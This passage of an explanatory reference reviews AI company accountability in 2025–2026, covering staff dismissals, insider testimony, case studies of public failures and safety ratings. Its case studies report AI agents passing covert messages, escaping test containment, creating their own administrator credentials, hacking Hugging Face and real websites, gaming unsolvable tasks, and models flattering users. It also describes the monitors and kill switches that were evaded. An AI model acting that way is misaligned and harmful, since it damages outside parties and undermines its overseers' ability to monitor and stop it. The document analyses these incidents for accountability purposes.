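OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had each broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no specifics. METR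 declined to comment on the dismissals.

The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI had not cleared. Wang's explanation covers why she could still open the inbox, but not whether she did so after the recruiting work ended. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. To support his claim that the firing was "pretextual", Balesni would need to show that colleagues had shared similar material and kept their jobs.

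Much of this is checkable in principle. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated request. Korbak's messages to METR exist, and there is presumably a policy on what he could say. OpenAI has good reason not to publish personnel files, but if the three agreed, it could let an independent lawyer examine them and publish the conclusion. Neither side appears to have released such records since October.

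All three worked on safety, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 90 of them have objected to something in the past six months because objecting is part of their job. If the company dismissed three at random, there would be a 73% chance that all three had recently objected. A higher dismissal rate among those who objected most forcefully than among the rest would be better evidence, but only OpenAI could calculate that. Two of the three also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and this is stronger evidence than their working on safety because far fewer people were involved in it.

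State law may not help Korbak much, because SB 53 doesn't protect warnings to an outside evaluator. As more evaluators work inside AI companies, staff need written guidance on what they may tell them. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments it began in November cover talks with employees.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access. Instead, OpenAI included METR among the four groups it invited in that November. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to restrict access, but the company had announced wider access before the dismissals and said throughout that it would keep its promise.

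They also warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible whatever the true reason for the dismissals, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing examples of what employees may and may not share with an evaluator, without discussing the three.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

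Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, went further than the dismissed researchers. In an open letter published in *Transformer* on 8 October 2026, he told researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He addressed the letter to people he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that for years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

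His argument is hard for an individual to answer, because someone who is fooling herself will also feel that she has good reasons to stay. But Hubinger and Marks don't fit the description well, since they stay while saying openly that the technology could kill everyone. Marks said in September that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Staff at every company can tell themselves the same thing, though they can't all be working for the most responsible one.

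The main reply to Bengio is Hirschman's point that when critics leave, those who remain object less. OpenAI has already seen departures on this scale. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of future, human-level AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Two years later, Robinson still called the company's culture "broken". The departures evidently did not fix it, although nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if those employees had stayed.

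Staying also has a drawback for someone who shares Bengio's fears. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling current chatbots came from researchers who were working on the dangers of future AI. Their work makes products both safer and easier to sell. Whether a researcher should leave therefore depends a good deal on her job. Someone who can halt a launch gives up much more by leaving than someone whose safety research mainly helps the company ship its next model.

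Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that he was making the move because competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. If METR gets access to the companies' systems, he can use what he knows without working for any of them. But there are few such jobs, and developers can still decide which evaluators to let in. Coxon instead urged researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

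Bengio also has a stake in the question, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that does safety research and might hire some of the employees who leave. His argument still merits consideration, since he makes it openly and it may lose him friends in the industry.

### How to weigh an insider's account

Insiders are good witnesses only to what they could see. Korbak can testify to what he told METR, and Coxon to what his colleagues said about extinction, though nobody can testify to whether extinction will happen. A pretraining researcher may know no more than an outsider about how often a chatbot gives wrong medicine doses, because another team has that information.

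Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures shows how the age and type of information affect its reliability. He had left OpenAI in April 2024 and gave the figure in August, so he must have relied partly on what others told him. But he could name many of the people who had left, and a reporter could check the names. His explanation of why they left deserves less trust than the number, because he was less well placed to know their reasons and acknowledged that he couldn't speak to the reasons for every resignation.

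Confidentiality makes vague warnings hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer knows that a chatbot gets 3% of doses wrong, but her contract forbids her to say so. She might say only that she is worried about the product, and so might a colleague who has no evidence. One way to tell them apart is to ask each of them to name a record the company could release, such as "the dosing test from March", without revealing its contents. If the engineer can name one, journalists and regulators know what to ask for, and the company has to explain a refusal. She could also give the details to a regulator in confidence.

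A critic's next job can also affect what she says. Benton's new employer needs AI companies to accept outside evaluation, and Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund that bets on the future of AI. These interests are a reason to look for confirmation from someone with different ones, but they don't make the claims false, and people often choose such jobs because of what they already believe. The companies have larger interests of their own. Nolan reported that when Coxon resigned, OpenAI was aiming for a stock market valuation above $1 trillion and Anthropic for one approaching $2 trillion. Both therefore had strong reasons to reassure the public.

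Several witnesses are better than one only if they learned what they know independently. Five former employees who all heard about a failed test from the same colleague add little to what that colleague could say. Hubinger and Marks were useful to Coxon partly because each wrote from his own position and still worked at the company he was describing.

When insiders disclose a document, it can matter very little who they are. In August 2025, journalists described a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, insiders had disclosed it anonymously, and Meta's legal team and chief ethicist had approved the rules. After its publication, the Senate opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general sent AI companies the warning described earlier. Far more people read Coxon's post than knew of the Meta document,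 but he described a danger in general terms. The document gave investigators a specific rule to ask about and the names of the departments that had approved it.

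## Case studies of what companies changed after failures became public

In each of the five cases below, a company changed something within weeks of a public failure. Some of the changes fixed only the faulty product, and both xAI and OpenAI announced new controls that failed within about two months. The table shows who noticed each failure and how soon the company commented on it. The Grok case has two rows because xAI's chatbot failed in two different ways.

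| Failure | Who noticed | When the company knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Some of OpenAI's testers, then users | A hunch before launch; certain by 27 April 2025 | 29 April, more fully on 2 May |
| ChatGPT and self-harm | Adam Raine's parents, after his death in April 2025 | Disputed | 26 August 2025, the day they sued |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users of X | 8 July 2025 | 8 July, with an explanation on 12 July |
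| Grok's sexualised images | Users of X and people in the pictures | Early January 2026 at the latest | Early January 2026 |
| The attack on Hugging Face | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the break-in | One team in late May 2026; the company as a whole on 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Anthropic | Between July and October 2026 | 9 October |

### OpenAI's flattering update

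On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, tend to please users at the expense of truth or good advice, a tendency known as sycophancy. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

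OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then tried the new model on a small number of users, who liked it. This trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

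Companies rarely admit that they overruled their own testers, and OpenAI didn't do so straight away. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had fallen short and listed some remedies. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller account that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had meanwhile told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published rules.

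OpenAI said it would now treat deception, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI was still testing its models for sycophancy in August 2025, when its GPT-5 system card listed scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5, where lower is better. Outsiders still can't tell whether a poor score has ever stopped a launch.

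OpenAI would probably have withdrawn the update without any press coverage, because the older version was ready to use and its own data showed a problem the same weekend. Publicity better explains why the company gave such a detailed account, since it could have repaired the model without mentioning its testers. But public pressure doesn't always favour caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users attached to the old model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

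### ChatGPT and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his plans. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, though that doesn't establish that anyone at the company read them.

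OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed the user to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. That figure could be right, but a count of referrals, like the one California will require, leaves out the times a safeguard failed.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it gave no failure rate. On 2 September it promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs of serious distress. Anyone could check that OpenAI had kept this promise, but the controls protect only teenagers who agree to link their accounts. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, reported that he bypassed them in about five minutes.

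Later safeguards depended less on parents. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and restricting what ChatGPT would discuss with those it judged to be under 18. The company had promised tests on mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025, and it reported the results for GPT-5.1 the next month. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026.

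OpenAI faced other pressure besides the lawsuit. The 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies the day before it was filed, and the FTC's orders followed two weeks later. OpenAI also said that some of the work was already under way, which is believable because a company would struggle to design account linking and staff an alert system from nothing in five weeks. The lawsuit probably led OpenAI to introduce the controls sooner and may have made them more extensive.

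### Grok's posts and pictures

xAI had promised better controls before its chatbot Grok started praising Hitler. In May 2025 Grok had brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, the social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. It said it would require a review of such changes, publish the instructions and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

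On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, which had a team monitoring Grok around the clock, said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. The company deleted posts, switched off Grok's replies on X and apologised on 12 July. It said old instructions had made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and that it had removed those instructions.

The failure did not delay xAI's next release, Grok 4, which came out on 9 July, a day after the posts. xAI did not publish a system card for it until August. On 14 July the company announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Talks must have begun before the posts appeared, but the department evidently didn't consider the posts a reason to stop.

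Around the turn of the year, people on X used Grok to undress or sexualise women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could estimate the scale of the failure without the company's logs, which is unusual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted in 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors. His statement doesn't refute the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without showing nudity.

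On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. The British government objected that this merely turned the abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for all users, including paying customers. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January.

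Reuters then used photographs of its own reporters to test the fix in Grok's private chatbot. The chatbot produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, even after some reporters had told it that the person in the photograph did not consent. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers, so xAI had dealt with the most visible part of the problem but left much of it in the private chatbot.

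Official pressure is the most convincing explanation for the January changes. xAI lost little by first adding a paywall, and it went further only after two countries had blocked the service and regulators had started to investigate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest sign of what became the Hugging Face attack to 12 May 2026, when an agent in training left other agents a note in an internal software store. OpenAI had never intended the store as a way for agents to communicate. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging similar messages and reaching the internet without permission.

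The people leading the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They closed off one route of access, rebuilt the store and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July agents had restored the message board and regained internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. One team had seen a warning roughly eight weeks before OpenAI told the public anything.

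A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. The next day, OpenAI linked them to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, and it says it then notified Hugging Face. Wheatley's report that Hugging Face told OpenAI several weeks after the attack is hard to reconcile with these dates, because OpenAI's public admission came only ten days after the break-in.

OpenAI disclosed much more over time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts at the end of July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own.

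OpenAI found that its training had reinforced attempts to get round a task's limits, which may have made the main model more likely to do so in the cybersecurity tests. The company ran those tests without its monitors or the safeguards it gives customers. With ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls in place, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in a later evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

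The tests also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't finish a task honestly kept looking for another way. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop, which may be a more lasting fix than closing each route to the internet as agents find it.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July in their independent inquiry into the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the warnings in May and most of the week in which agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public has only OpenAI's account of those periods.

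The problem also extended beyond the model behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra created a new administrator credential for itself.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, the company's largest planned training run was also still on hold. OpenAI restricted internet access, extended its monitoring and wrote clearer rules on who could stop a run. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

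On 20 September an agent working on a search task reached the internet anyway and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed it by a wide margin. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which could explain part of the delay.

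Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August measures had been insufficient. They were clearly insufficient for containment, but detection had improved a great deal. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to the agents.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and added barriers in two independent layers. The pause began before the public knew about the escape, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. But by then the company had been under intense scrutiny for two months, and may well have expected the incident to come out.

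Kahn also reports that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Transluce, one of the outside evaluators, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's questions about this, and outsiders could not tell whether the company's list was complete.

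The attack was only one reason for OpenAI's caution. Its *Preparedness Framework* already said that the company would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out in July. In August OpenAI warned that Astra might reach that level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. OpenAI gives both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for its stricter safeguards, so it would probably have taken some of the August measures without the attack. The reason for the September pause is clearer, because OpenAI said that training would resume once it had closed the gap the agent had used and tested the system further.

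### The rules OpenAI set in November

OpenAI turned several emergency measures into standing rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. A safety review must assess the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to ordinary staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

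日本時事新聞 reports that a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if Control Room breaks down. In September, however, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a model after a person had started to investigate. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time. Another new rule addresses this delay better by automatically stopping a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

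The move to staff use is the most delicate step because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and the staff's Slack messages, which the company calls a major change in risk. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research. But once staff use the model, the company relies more on alignment and less on isolation. The tests before this move are therefore very important. They include replaying records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves.

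OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new barriers. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, so working offline hasn't settled the containment problem. It is much better to discover this in a deliberate test than through another company's servers, but OpenAI will have to repeat the test with every stronger model. Outside researchers also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and the company says it has since extended that monitoring.

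Outsiders can't time the 35-second stop or attend a safety review. OpenAI's pauses are more credible evidence of change because, according to the company, they significantly delayed its research. The next real test of the rules will come when a model fails a review while a competitor is about to launch.

### What outside evaluators were promised

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November with four outside groups gives them less access than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company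 hasn't approved in advance. None of the four groups can read the company's Slack.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it had given them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even the narrower pilot is far more than most developers offer.

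The restrictions on conversations matter because OpenAI missed the warnings in May partly because of a gap between its own teams. An assessor who talks only to approved staff and can't see what employees write to one another may easily miss a similar gap. OpenAI's models can also read its Slack once staff start using them, while its safety assessors can't, which is a little odd.

### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

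On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed the first of its own models' break-ins. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests behind all four incidents Anthropic eventually found. In these tests, the models were told they were in a simulation. One model published a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

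The faulty set-up does not fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic edited the record of one incident so that it held stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Given this version, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. The company nonetheless considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

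On 9 October Anthropic reported a different and milder problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam.

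Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported. Both views are reasonable, because one false tip does little damage if nobody acts on it, but a detective who did act on it could have lost days, and only Anthropic could have warned the police. The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the time to notice, but a deadline like those in OpenAI's disclosure framework would shorten only the time to report.

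Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations of every model, not only the one that sent the tip. Anthropic could learn less about how its products will act once customers have them, because a model that searches a saved copy of the web may behave differently from one on live sites. The suspension covers only evaluations, although some of the unintended actions happened while staff were using Claude for their work.

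Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more targeted safeguard, a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent test records and found several faulty set-ups that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

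Anthropic announced the suspension in the same report that made the incidents public, so police criticism of the delay can't have prompted it. Anthropic's own findings are a simpler explanation. The company had also seen OpenAI pause its training twice over similar failures, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives any company a reason to deal with known problems early.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

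In April 2026, Anthropic decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. No public failure preceded the decision. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a later review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings at least partly support Anthropic's stated reason.

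Anthropic may have had other motives. Announcing that a model is too capable for general release is good advertising, and serving a small group of partners takes less computing power than serving the public. Outsiders can't separate these motives from concern about safety, but any of them could have led Anthropic to limit the release without a scandal.

The restriction also gave Anthropic time to prepare safeguards. On 9 June, about two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The new model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. But limiting who could use Mythos Preview did not prevent the failures that Anthropic disclosed in July, because those happened in tests before release.

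After a model that only OpenAI's staff were using pursued actions they didn't want, the company built a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user. Before bringing the model back, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. This is close to the before-and-after test that critics ask for, although a fairer test would also include situations that the monitor's developers had never seen.

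### Repairs, rules and promises

The middle column below lists only changes that a company applied to a later release or wrote into its standing rules. OpenAI's offline training qualifies because the company kept it after the September pause ended, though outsiders cannot verify that it did. Anthropic's suspension of internet access is in the last column because it could end at any time.

| Case | Repairs to one product | Lasting changes to release rules | Promises not yet checked |
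|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Return to the earlier GPT-4o | Sycophancy tests, with scores published for GPT-5 | Blocking a launch over behaviour when users' ratings look good |
| ChatGPT and self-harm | Parental controls; age estimates | Tests on mental health and emotional reliance before release | Alerts that reach parents in time |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Removal of the faulty instructions | None that outsiders can confirm | Review of changes to instructions; monitoring around the clock |
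| Grok's sexualised images | Limits on editing pictures of real people, which Reuters found incomplete | None that outsiders can confirm | Blocking such edits for all users |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Rebuilt test systems; new barriers after the September escape | Offline training; safety reviews before staff use and before release | The 35-second stop; safety cases; "employee-like access" for evaluators |
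| Claude's actions on real websites | A classifier that blocks escapes from tests | None that outsiders can confirm | Suspension of live internet access in internal evaluations |

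## Ratings of the same companies repeated over time

Ratings score the large developers at intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. This makes them better evidence about the industry as a whole than case studies, which start from a failure and so leave out developers that had none that year. The results for 2025 and 2026 are mixed. More developers have published safety frameworks, but four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause. Overall safety grades have barely moved, and the main transparency score has dropped, partly because its questions changed.

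### The AI Safety Index

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public documents and survey answers from companies. A panel of outside reviewers then grades the companies from A+ to F in six areas. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every area. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, and averages them.

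| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2025 and 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | A−, then B+ | C, then B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | B, then B− | C, then C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | B, then B− | D+, then C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D, then D+ | D+, then C− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | C+, then D | D+, then D |
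| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D both times | F, then D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F, then D− | F both times |

The average for these seven companies rose from 1.40 to 1.47. The 2026 edition also includes grades for Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and Mistral (0.33), and counting them lowers the 2026 average to 1.27, below the earlier 1.40.

Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful. If five reviewers grade each area, a single reviewer raising one grade from B to B+ adds 0.01 to the overall score. The panel also changed, with four of the six reviewers from summer 2025 among the seven in 2026, and people can interpret the same standard differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the average for the four who served both times, which would show how much of the change came from the new members.

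The indicators also changed, and their number rose from 33 to 37. Information sharing now includes whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a political position than a disclosure. That makes it hard to tell whether the lower grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean they became less open. Another new indicator covers serious incidents and how companies responded. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C, and reviewers cited the Raine case.

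xAI's fall of 0.58 is too large to put down to a reviewer or two. The Future of Life Institute criticised it for Grok's sexualised images and for "gaping holes" in its risk tests. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time, and that costs a company twice, because answering the survey is itself an indicator and the answers can supply evidence for others. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either.

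The institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the index's reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This probably makes the grades harsher than another panel's would be. It matters less for the trend, because a panel that is equally harsh in both years would still detect an improvement.

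Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for indicators such as protecting safeguards from retraining, because anyone can retrain an open model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half the companies had answered it. But five companies had also taken part in late 2025.

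The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The grades therefore don't cover the period of greatest pressure, OpenAI's pauses or its new disclosure rules.

### Weaker pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic's change is the clearest. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its framework removed this pledge and left the company to consider a pause in light of competitors' actions. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements according to competitors' behaviour.

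The staff letter on pacing gave the main argument for such conditions, that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. But if each of four companies will pause only when the other three do, all four may continue even though each would rather stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but none of them has offered to pause first.

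Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C to B−. Reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside review, although one of them thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A framework can evidently earn a higher grade for its detail even after the company drops the commitment that would be hardest to keep.

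Weaker pledges don't prove that a company will behave worse. OpenAI paused its own work twice in the months after the report, without waiting for anyone. But with weaker pledges, outsiders can't predict a pause, or accuse a company of breaking its word when it doesn't pause.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts more weight on such wording, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, checked 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median for all 12 companies was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would score 54%.

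Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which still contained the pause pledge. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, so its placing of Anthropic and OpenAI on top adds little to SaferAI's same result.

SaferAI's researchers tracked revisions to xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, released in August, dropped both the thresholds and the commitment to outside testing. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but it didn't publish one. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its pause pledge, so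 critics can at least dispute its reasons.

### Promises made to governments

Developers have also made promises directly to governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a model.

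A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so some companies may have guarded their model weights well without saying so. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because there is no comparable measurement from before 2023 and companies would have done some of these things anyway.

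At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That promise is hard to reconcile with a framework that makes a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 original signatories had not kept every part of the promise.

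More companies have published frameworks since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with a framework announced it in 2025. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories by then still had none, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which also calls for a framework, but signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't necessarily have to publish them in full.

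### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The low disclosure scores quoted at the start of this reference come from its 2024 edition. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then challenge its scores.

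| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who wrote the companies' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

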